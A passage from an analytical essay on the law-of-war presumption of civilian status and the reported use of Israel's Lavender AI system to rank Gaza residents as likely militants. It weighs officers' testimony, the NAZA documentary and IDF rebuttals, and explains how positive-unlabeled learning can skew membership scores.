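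The study matters most for wars against armed groups, because Protocol II has no article on doubt. The ICRC thinks "the same balanced approach" seems justified in those wars. It is less clear whether customary law contains a true presumption. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, concludes that it contains one for persons but calls the required level of doubt "unsettled". Nasu and Watts call the presumption's customary status itself unsettled, partly because states seldom reveal how they choose targets or whether they think the law requires them to choose that way.

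### The American reversal

From its first edition in 2015, the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. According to the manual, a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The manual still forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

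The department changed its position on 31 July 2023. Its revised manual requires commanders to presume that the law protects every person and object from attack unless what they know at the time points to a military objective. This presumption is the "starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgment. In an example Schmitt quotes from the manual, a commander must presume that a person is a civilian if nothing indicates that he belongs to the armed forces. A footnote adds that the rule does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The first precaution listed is to review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information.

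Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, said in the Department of Defense announcement that the update gave "greater clarity" on rules critical for protecting civilians. Several military lawyers disagreed. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) warns that the change could endanger both groups. Nasu and Watts object that the American presumption, unlike Article 50(1), is not limited to cases of doubt, and fear that it will make soldiers hesitate. Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a companion piece on practical concerns, complains that advisers must now apply a presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also finds significant legal change but confusion about how to implement it.

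These complaints conflict, because a text that leaves the required certainty open cannot by itself require too much of it. The revised text requires only that the information "indicates" a lawful target, and it does not say how strongly. But the revision did change the commander's starting point. Under the old manual he needed something better than speculation, while under the new one he must treat a person as protected unless he has information that removes the protection. This change determines how a targeting database should treat the many people about whom it holds no useful evidence.

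The 2023 text still appears to be in force. Sari cited it as the current edition in 2026, and none of the dozen most recent articles in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* listing in late November 2026 announced a revision.

Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams meant to limit civilian harm. Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the department gutted its programme for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and that the department may partly restore it. The department told Congress on 10 August 2026 that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war", which Human Rights Watch's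 *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes. These changes do not alter the written presumption of civilian status, but they may well affect how much checking is feasible, because fewer people are available to do it.

### Whether the standard depends on the stakes

Under most of these positions, the required certainty varies with the circumstances. Even Norway, which uses a more-likely-than-not test, weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The harder dispute is how far a target's value can lower the standard.

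Schmitt and Schauss go furthest, holding that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. Under their test, an attack is lawful if the value of the desired military effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, is greater than the value of the harm to civilians if the attacker has the wrong target, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

The probability of achieving the effect has three parts: correct identification, the chance that the strike kills the target, and how closely his death is connected to the effect the attacker wants. The last part matters because a group may replace a dead commander within a week. For an attack on a person, the chance that the strike kills is normally the same whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out. Write *p* for the probability that he is a lawful target, *M* for the military value of his death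 (already reduced if it might not have the desired effect), and *C* for the weight given to a civilian's death. The comparison then becomes:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose, with invented values, that *C* is 1 and a low-level fighter's death is worth 0.25. Then *p* must exceed 80 per cent. If a senior commander's death is worth 4, *p* need only exceed 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, the comparison would favour killing a man who is three times as likely to be a civilian as to be the commander.

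Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulas mechanically. They say that nobody can measure the values precisely, that a reasonable commander must decide when there is enough certainty, and that speculation is never enough. But they also write that disrupting enemy command may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification", and the invented case follows from that reasoning. Their reasoning is hard to reconcile with a rule that a person whose status is in doubt must be treated as a civilian. They defend it by analogy with proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify more civilian harm. However, proportionality applies to bystanders near a lawful target, and here it is still uncertain whether there is a lawful target at all.

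As Schmitt and Schauss summarise the work of Adil Haque, a legal scholar who also draws on moral philosophy, an attacker needs at least a reasonable belief that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it. The less dangerous it would be to spare the person, the more certain the attacker must be. Haque gives the example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier may attack only if he is reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough. If they seem about to attack many more, reasonable belief is enough.

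Haque justifies this partly by the principle that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one. Schmitt and Schauss object that the principle comes from outside the law. Their objection is fair against his upper levels, which appear in no treaty and which a frightened soldier would struggle to tell apart. It is weaker against the minimum, which is close to the tribunal's question about reasonable belief and does not let a person's value as a target outweigh evidence that he is probably a civilian.

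Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, borrows his levels of certainty from the constitutional law on police searches. He would accept reasonable suspicion for attacks on enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional battle, but ask for a preponderance of the evidence, roughly more likely than not, before an attack on a civilian thought to be taking part in the fighting. For unconventional targets far from active fighting, he wants something like clear and convincing proof. The scheme is easier to teach than a formula, but it assumes that the attacker already knows which kind of target he is facing. That is usually in doubt when the target is an insurgent in civilian clothes.

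Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because how much certainty is needed depends on both the military advantage and the risk of misidentification. He is probably right that no single level fits both a firefight and a planned strike. But a variable standard can still have a minimum, and several of the national positions he collects seem to set one.

### Whether the standard is a probability

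The probability that a person is a fighter matters, because it is hard to reasonably believe that someone is a fighter when he is probably a civilian. But an attacker also needs evidence about that particular person, beyond statistics about people like him. The American manual says that being a male of military age is not, on its own, a sufficient basis for attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of the military-age men in a district were fighters. Any one of them would more likely than not be a fighter, but attacking him on that basis alone would still be unlawful under the manual.

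Haque's test also requires the evidence to be substantial or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all, rather than suspending judgment. Two files might both indicate an 80 per cent chance of membership, one based on a single intercepted call and the other on months of observation from several sources. One more report could easily overturn the estimate based on the call. Denmark's manual reflects this concern by asking for several types of information, preferably independent of each other, which three alerts from the same telephone would not provide.

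### Doubt about what a person is doing

Doubt can concern a person's conduct as well as his membership of a group. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a man digging a hole beside a road, who may be planting a bomb or mending a pipe. Article 50(1), read literally, does not cover this doubt, because it addresses doubt about whether someone "is a civilian", and the man may be a civilian in either case. The question is whether he has lost his protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

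The better view is that doubt about a person's conduct counts, as well as doubt about their identity. Article 57 requires the attacker to verify that no rule of the Protocol prohibits the attack, including the rules that protect civilians who are not taking part in fighting and fighters who have surrendered. Melzer's guidance extends the presumption itself to doubt about participation. The American text does so in effect, since it presumes that people are protected from attack, whatever the reason for the protection. The verification that Israel's Supreme Court required in the Targeted Killings judgment also covered both conduct and identity. A lawyer who insists on the wording of Article 50(1) can still argue that the duty to consider doubt about conduct comes from another source.

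Doubt about the facts is different from disagreement about the law. More surveillance may show whether the digger has a bomb, but it cannot settle whether assembling bombs in a workshop is direct participation, which lawyers dispute even when they agree on what the man did. Article 50(1) was written for uncertainty about a person and does not specify which legal theory a state should adopt. A force has to choose one before its analysts start labelling people. If the file then contains only the label "direct participant", an officer reading it cannot tell whether the analyst saw the man plant a bomb or relied on the broader American view of bomb makers.

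### What a faithful representation must preserve

Software can express these rules in many ways, and the choice of numerical thresholds raises problems of its own. Any version that claims to follow the law needs at least the following:

- A civilian default. A person starts as protected and remains so until specific, reliable information about him justifies a different conclusion. A blank entry, an old entry or a resemblance to known fighters does not remove the protection.
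- A duty to seek more information. The system has to be able to show that the evidence is thin or contradictory, and what further checks might resolve the doubt. If those checks are feasible, the attacker must make them, and if serious doubt remains afterwards he must hold fire.
- A judgment made at the time of attack. Someone has to decide whether the law allows an attack on this person now, using current information about who he is and what he is doing. An approval from last week can inform that decision, but new evidence that he has surrendered or left the group must be able to reverse it.

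## What has been reported about Lavender and how Israel's military replies

Press reports about Israel's Lavender system describe officers who met none of these requirements, and the Israeli military denies the reports. The reports are based mainly on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. All six had served during the war in Gaza and worked with AI that generated targets. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* appeared on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call.

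McKernan and Davies (2024) published a parallel report, *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, in the Guardian. According to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper. The Guardian's editors evidently found the officers credible, but the two reports do not provide two independent sets of witnesses.

### From surveillance data to a list of names

Before the war, the officers said, the army used the term "human target" only for senior operatives whom its rules allowed it to kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's role, find his address and establish when he was there. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every operative of Hamas's military wing. Staff could do the old checks by hand for a few dozen commanders, but not for tens of thousands of junior fighters. A senior officer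 whom Abraham calls B. added that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, so the army did not know who they were. It needed software to identify members of the group, which is harder than locating known members.

Lavender's developers gave it information about known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which traits these people shared and looked for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Abraham's examples of these traits come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which describes a similar "target machine". Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's rating, and so can frequent changes of phone or address, though many civilians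 also change both in a war.

The best evidence for this design comes from the military's own staff. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool relied on positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier on known members and a large group of people whose status is unknown. Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Abraham obtained slides and footage of what appears to be the same lecture, in which the officer says that his team ranks the results and sets the threshold, and that people make the final decisions. He was speaking before the war and had no reason to discredit the tool, but the lecture cannot show how officers used Lavender in the autumn of 2023.

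Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. According to B., this was the peak, and the number "changed all the time" because it depended on the rating threshold the army set. On days when the army ran out of targets with high enough ratings, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. McKernan and Davies likewise write that the database had identified 37,000 potential targets "at one stage". The figure is therefore not a count of the people the army attacked or killed on the basis of a rating.

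B.'s account of the threshold suggests that a person's status in the software can change when only the threshold has changed. To use invented figures, if a man has a rating of 65 and the threshold drops overnight from 70 to 60, he becomes a possible target, though he has done nothing in the meantime and nobody has learned anything new about him.

### Twenty seconds of review

At first the army used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists. From that point officers essentially had to treat a marking as an order, and they were not required to ask why the software had chosen someone or to look at the underlying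 intelligence. The meaning of the remaining 10 per cent depends on how the army drew the sample and what the checkers counted as correct. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is a wider category than a fighting role.

For suspected junior militants, the one remaining check on the person was whether the target was male, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. An officer might, for instance, listen to the target's voice. This check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a male civilian or a man who had stopped fighting. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and felt that he had "zero added value as a human". An assessment of the expected harm to bystanders still followed.

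Some of the officers defended the method. One argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior militant and must accept some mistakes. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. These remarks make the accounts somewhat more credible, since people who wanted only to discredit the army would be unlikely to defend it.

### Former members, helpers and borrowed phones

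One source asked whether someone who had left Hamas still counted as an operative, and whether an unpaid helper did. He called this "a vague boundary". None of the officers described a rule for taking people off the list once they had left. A., who served in a target operation room, said that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". If he is right, the army's practice was similar to the database flag that never expires, except that it had a limit of up to two years. A fighter who had quit for good 18 months earlier would be protected under Melzer's account of how membership ends. The American approach would also protect him if he had left in a way the other side could verify.

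A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. This affects many people besides those employees, because the software looks for others who communicate as they do. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared an operative's name and nickname.

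B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". Another source said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, because they lose them, lose contact with their families or hand them to a friend. In such cases, the intelligence about the original owner might be accurate, but verification fails at the last of Sari's four steps, confirming that the person found is the person sought.

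### Waiting for the person to come home

The army's surveillance systems linked people to their family homes, and several tracking programs detected when they returned. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a marked person came home. The sources said the army preferred to attack people at home, usually at night, because they were easiest to find there. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. It also warned that neither cell tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough to establish that a particular person is in a particular place.

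In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand names into the tracking programs, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and everyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said the list later grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Another said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

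An alert could be out of date within hours. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house with his family by the time the air force bombed his home at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Three sources said they had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a family's home and later found that the intended target was not there. These accounts concern the last stage of the verification duty.

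Two of the officers also said that the army accepted a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior operative, up to 15 according to one and up to 20 according to the other. The officers said that software estimated how many people were in a target's house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. After strikes on junior operatives, they said, the army no longer checked whether it had killed the target. If that is true, it could not learn from those strikes how often Lavender was wrong.

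The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. Most homes in Gaza had been damaged or destroyed by then.

### The military's replies in 2024

The Israel Defense Forces replied in a statement to the Guardian, which the IDF has published in full. The military denied having any AI that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the directives' further restrictions.

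The military said that a person is a lawful target if identified as a member of an organised armed group or if directly participating in hostilities, and that its policy had not changed during the war. It did not say when a person stops meeting either condition. Its position on members is also simpler than the one in the Targeted Killings judgment, which treated them as civilians and made the lawfulness of targeting them depend on their conduct.

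In the rest of the statement, the military said that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that commanders judge proportionality on the information they have before the strike. It said it reviews targets before attacking them and chooses munitions with nearby civilians in mind. It also said that it uses some unguided bombs, as other developed militaries do, but that most of its munitions are precision-guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

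UPI (2024) reported that military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations. The military later told the Washington Post, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, that such tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on any recommendation. The military's own explainer, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, presents the technology as support for intelligence analysis.

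The military's denial that any of its systems is used to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation about "finding new terrorists". Both can be true if the military had stopped using that tool, or if it does not count ranking people by their resemblance to militants as prediction. The claim about independent checks is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because directives can require a check that staff under pressure skip. But the officers also said the army had approved the shortcut, which would make it policy.

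The Washington Post's investigation offers some support from sources other than Abraham's. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, senior officers had debated the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny.

### The film NAZA

Abraham returned to the subject with the film-maker Rachel Szor in *NAZA*, an 80-minute documentary whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026) lists the Guardian among the producers. The film premiered at the Venice festival on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize.

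Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, report interviewing 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and concealing their identities. They had already published some of this testimony in earlier investigations, and Abraham was involved in both projects. The directors do not specify how many people appear in both groups, so the 24 and the six cannot simply be added to give 30 witnesses.

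Some of the testimony closely resembles what he reported in 2024. According to Screen Daily, one interviewee would rather leave the identification of targets to AI than to "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas". B. said nearly the same thing and may be the same man. The figure of 20 civilians for a junior operative also appeared in 2024.

One new allegation is that commanders approved a strike they expected to kill about 500 civilians. The highest figure in the 2024 investigation was about 300, for an attack on the Hamas brigade commander Ayman Nofal. An officer also describes hundreds of cases in which he could hear ordinary family life, such as prayer or a crying baby, before he cleared the bombing. Szor told Screen Daily that people were now speaking in Hebrew and on camera, whereas the military had denied earlier newspaper reports. The new allegations mostly concern how many civilian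 deaths commanders accepted and what officers knew about the people inside, and they add little about how Lavender rates people or when it stops treating someone as a militant.

The directors conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional, and they endorse calling it genocide. The military rejects both charges. Knowing how accurate Lavender's ratings were or how long an officer's review took would not settle that dispute.

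### The military's seven points

The military's first reply to the film, which the IDF published on 11 September 2026, objected that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities, or even whether they had served. It said that people alone select and approve strikes. Three days later Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reported that the military called that allegation completely false. On 1 October the military issued a longer rebuttal. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, sets out its seven points:

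1. Binding directives clearly distinguish military operatives from uninvolved civilians. They prohibit deliberate strikes on civilians and require the army to reduce the risk to them as far as feasible.
2. The military has never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number".
3. AI has never independently selected targets. Only authorised intelligence officers identify them, professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to attack.
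4. Directives have never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.
5. Lavender is not a database of targets approved for attack, but one that assists intelligence analysts.
6. Directives do not allow the army to treat an evacuation warning as permission to strike an area while disregarding the civilians who remain.
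7. The military assesses the aftermath of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians. These assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

The military also complained that the film-makers had not put the allegations to it before release and had refused to give it a copy. *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that the military based its reply partly on the account of a representative who attended a public screening. According to the military, the film contains no directives or records from the time, and its accounts of strikes lack the dates, places and casualty figures needed to check them.

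### Whether the witnesses saw enough

The military mainly argues that the interviewees saw only the early stages of targeting. In i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official describes a seven-stage process and says that all the interviewees served in the first stage, with no access to the later ones. It is unclear how the official knew this, since the military had said that nobody could verify the interviewees' service, but the official may have inferred it from what they described. Shapiro (2026) reports in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the military also faulted the film for leaving out the planners who reduce civilian harm, the lawyers who review strikes and the commanders who approve or reject them.

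Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, also argues that the film treats part of the targeting chain as the whole, and that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm only fed into the decisions. Zehavi, in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage*, accuses the film-makers of misreading careful efforts to prevent civilian deaths, a subject she describes as her specialty.

This argument is a serious objection to the claim about 500 civilians, because an intelligence officer may remember an early estimate for an area and never learn that planners later chose a smaller bomb or waited until people had left. It is a much weaker objection to the claims about Lavender. According to the military's own third point, intelligence officers identify targets, so they are well placed to describe how long they spent on a name and what they looked at. A. and B. also said they had served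 in target operation rooms, which suggests that they saw more than the first stage.

Lawyers and commanders could still have caught an officer's mistake about who someone was if they had looked at the underlying intelligence, but it is unknown whether they did. Defence sources quoted in Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* say that hundreds of potential targets were rejected during the approval stages because of proportionality concerns or because hostages might be present. They do not cite doubt about whether the target was a fighter as a reason.

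The officers' accounts also conflict. One source, E., said that the heavy bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. The others said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said it extended tracking to everyone on them a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. E. may have seen only part of the campaign, but the disagreement makes it harder to estimate how many people the army attacked after only the 20-second check.

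The military's denials only partly contradict the six officers' account. None of the officers claimed that Lavender attacked anyone by itself. They said that people approved its choices almost without looking, which is compatible with the military's statement that AI never "independently" selected a target. But in a passage of its 1 October rebuttal quoted by i24NEWS, the military also said that AI does not determine whom the army designates as a target. This contradicts the officers, who said that a marking by Lavender was in effect an order. Neither side has published records that would settle the matter, such as a log of how long officers spent on each name.

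Outside analysts have not been able to settle the dispute either. RUSI, a British defence institute, finds in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence points to a preference for speed over accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. IEMed (2025) describes Lavender more cautiously, as a tool that helps combine intelligence into target profiles.

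There is good evidence that Israel built software to rank people by their resemblance to known militants. It is plausible that officers approved many of the software's selections with almost no further check, since several people with direct experience described this in detail. But that claim depends on anonymous testimony that the military denies.

### What the claims would mean for the two rules

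Suppose "Where's Daddy?" shows three men asleep at home. The first has a continuous combat function in Hamas's military wing. Both the ICRC's reading of the law and the broader American and Israeli reading allow an attack on him at any time, so the strike's legality depends mainly on precautions and on whether the expected harm to his family and neighbours is excessive.

The second man belongs to no armed group but has carried ammunition to fighters several times. On Melzer's reading, he is a civilian between deliveries, and attacking him in bed is unlawful however few bystanders are there. On Boothby's reading, he may remain open to attack until he stops for good, again subject to proportionality. The third man is a civil defence worker whose calls resemble a militant's. He has never taken part in the fighting, so he is protected on every reading.

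The alert is the same for all three men. Coming home is not evidence of fighting, and on Melzer's reading, the tool would tend to locate the second man at times when the law protects him.

Whether the army presumes that a man is a civilian depends on how it uses Lavender's rating. If a high rating is only a reason to investigate him, the army can treat him as a civilian until analysts find specific evidence against him. If a high rating and a male voice are enough, the army treats him as a fighter unless someone happens to notice a mistake, and nobody is assigned to look for one.

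| Claim | Where it stands | Meaning for the time rule | Meaning for the presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender brings together intelligence on suspected militants | Agreed | Entries need dates, because people join and leave | None, if analysts use it only as a starting point |
| Software rates people by their resemblance to known militants | Disputed; the 2023 presentation supports it | Resemblance does not show when a role began or ended | Resemblance alone does not remove protection |
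| The army lowered the threshold when targets ran short | Disputed in substance; B.'s account, with no specific reply from the military | A person's label changes although his conduct has not | Less evidence is enough to displace the civilian default |
| Officers checked only that junior targets were male | Disputed; the military says analysts examine each target | Nobody would notice that a man had left | The default is reversed for men with high ratings |
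| Lavender marked former members and loose affiliates | Disputed; number unknown | Those who had left or never fought were protected, at home as elsewhere | Doubt about their role called for further checks |
| A tool signals when a marked person reaches a location | Human Rights Watch confirmed the function; extent of use unknown | A home strike may be lawful against a member, subject to proportionality, and unlawful against an occasional participant | Being at home does not resolve doubt about status |
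| The army bombed homes without rechecking that the target was there | Disputed; the military says it reviews targets before strikes | Old information stands in for a judgment at the time of attack | The attacker has not confirmed who is in the house |
| How many people the army killed because of a Lavender rating | Unknown | Nobody can count those who were protected when they died | Nobody can count the mistakes about status |

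## What a score of likely membership measures

Positive-unlabeled learning, the method that Unit 8200's head of AI described in 2023, starts from a list of known members of an armed group and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has established. Most classifiers learn from examples of each category, here confirmed fighters and confirmed civilians. Armies keep files on fighters but have little reason to confirm that anyone is a civilian, so this method uses the rest of the population, including undiscovered fighters, in place of confirmed civilians.

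Published accounts of Lavender differ on what its score measures. In a netzpolitik.org interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes a statistical "likeness" to known militants, converted to a scale from 1 to 100. His co-author Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, says in the same interview that the score represents the probability of membership in militant groups or of closeness to them. These are different quantities, since a fighter's mother may be very close to an armed group without being a member.

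### From being known to being a member

Software can learn from such data how likely it is that a person with a given pattern of calls, payments and movements is already on the list of known members. The army wants to know how likely he is to be a member, whether or not anyone has noticed him. A result that Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008 connects the two, on two assumptions. Everyone on the list must really be a member. The list must also be a random sample of the membership, so that every member had the same chance *c* of ending up on it, whatever his rank or habits. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls *c* the label frequency. Then, for people with any given pattern of data:

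chance of being listed = *c* × chance of being a member

chance of being a member = chance of being listed / *c*

In an invented town with 1,000 members, the army has listed 200, so *c* is 0.2. Of 100 people who share a certain pattern, 12 are on the list. Dividing 12 per cent by 0.2 gives 60 per cent, or 60 members among the 100. Twelve of those are listed, which leaves 48 members among the 88 unlisted people. An unlisted person with this pattern therefore has about a 55 per cent chance of being a member.

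The army can do this calculation only if it knows how many members there are. If the town had 500 members instead of 1,000, *c* would be 0.4 and the same 12 per cent would mean 30 members among the 100. Analysts might have an outside estimate of the group's size, or they could investigate a small random sample of the population and count the members. The reported check of Lavender would not have supplied this number, because the army drew its sample from people the software had already selected.

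A wrong *c* multiplies everyone's estimate by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. A system can therefore rank people correctly even when the estimates it displays are badly wrong.

### When the known members are unusual

The ranking itself fails if the known members are not a random sample. According to *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022), the random-sample assumption fails in many practical situations. One reason, given in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018), is that the labelled cases may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Intelligence work is prone to both problems. Agencies follow commanders because they are important, and learn most about people who talk on phones the agencies can tap. According to the officers, Israel had tracked senior operatives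 closely and junior ones hardly at all.

The table shows another invented town of 1,000 people. Of its 400 members, the army knows of 40, so *c* is 0.1 on average. The army found most of those 40 by watching who talks to commanders.

| | Often phone commanders | Rarely use a phone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Known members | 30 | 10 |
| Share on the list | 6% | 2% |
| Formula's estimate of members | 60% | 20% |
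| Actual members | 100 (20%) | 300 (60%) |

The formula ranks the two groups in the wrong order. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the software would mark everyone in the first group, though four-fifths of them are not members, including relatives, officials, drivers and a plumber. It would mark nobody in the second group, which contains three-quarters of the members.

If developers tested the software on known members left out of its training data, they would miss the problem, because those names come from the same skewed list as the names used for training. Here the software would find about three-quarters of the left-out members, since 30 of the 40 known members are in the first group, but only a quarter of all members.

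Statisticians have partial remedies. In *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) propose a test that compares the real labels with artificial ones generated as if the selection had been random, and recommend running it before choosing an algorithm. Bekker and colleagues account for how the labels were assigned when training a classifier, and report better classifiers even when that process is not fully understood. These methods still need some assumption about how people got onto the list. Unit 8200 has not published how it corrected for its own surveillance habits, if it did.

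### Civil defence workers on the list

The other assumption is that everyone on the list really is a member. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) calls this the "no false positive" assumption. Lavender's developers violated it if the training data for "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, as one of Abraham's sources said. The claim comes from a single anonymous person, but one who had worked with the team.

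A few such names can badly distort the scores. Suppose the list in the first invented town, where *c* is 0.2, includes ten of the 100 workers in a rescue service. Ten per cent of the rescue workers are then on the list, and the formula turns this into a 50 per cent chance that any one of the 100 is a fighter, although none is. This can happen even if the software has no data on anyone's job, because night shifts, calls to the same dispatcher and quick trips to bombed buildings would identify the rescue workers well enough.

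Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, stresses in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that the broader definition of an operative that B. described leads to the same mistake in a different way. An army can withdraw a broad definition quickly, but if the training list contains the wrong people, their habits will keep affecting the scores until somebody corrects the list and retrains the software.

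### Four facts behind one number

A single score can lump together many different facts about a person. A hypothetical rescue worker, for example, has a membership score of 85. He works for the civil defence service of a territory whose government belongs to the same movement as an armed group. A ministry pays his salary, he shares a WhatsApp group with officials, and he has replaced his phone twice this year.

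The score shows only that the man's data resemble those of people on the list, possibly for reasons unrelated to fighting. He reaches bombed buildings within minutes because that is his job, but location data would show the same journey for a militant who went there just as fast to recover weapons.

Whether a civil defence worker counts as a member depends on which organisation is meant. If he works for a government run by a movement with an armed wing, an analyst who checks for "affiliation" could honestly record a score that marks him as a likely member as correct. But if he does not belong to the armed wing, he is protected even under the broader American and Israeli view of membership. In wars between states, Protocol I also gives civil defence personnel specific protection. They generally lose it only if they commit harmful acts outside their proper tasks and ignore a warning.

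Continuous combat function is a narrower category still. If the rescue worker left his job to keep the armed wing's accounts, the ICRC and the United States would disagree about whether he could be targeted as a member. A designer who labels him a positive example adopts the American view, perhaps without knowing about the dispute.

A civilian loses protection from attack only while directly participating in hostilities. If a rescue driver once hid ammunition in his truck and drove it to a firing position, he lost his protection during that trip. A score built from months of calls cannot show whether he is making such a trip now. It can also miss someone who is participating. A neighbour with a score of 5 may lawfully be attacked while he is firing a mortar from his roof, despite his low score.

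Each stricter test of membership reduces the number of people an army may attack. Suppose 100 people have high scores. Of these, 90 have some affiliation with the movement, 60 of those 90 belong to its armed wing, and 45 of those 60 have a continuous combat function. The software's precision is then 90, 60 or 45 per cent, depending on which test the checkers applied. The 90 per cent reported for Lavender is for affiliation, and nobody has published figures for armed-wing membership or continuous combat function.

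Andersin makes a common estimate, multiplying the reported 37,000 people by the reported 10 per cent error rate, to suggest that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians as Hamas members. The result is 3,700, but the 37,000 was a peak that depended on the score threshold, and the error rate came from a sample that may have used a different threshold. The result could also be too low as a count of civilians, since some of the people correctly identified as affiliated with Hamas were presumably not fighters.

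### What phones and faces can establish

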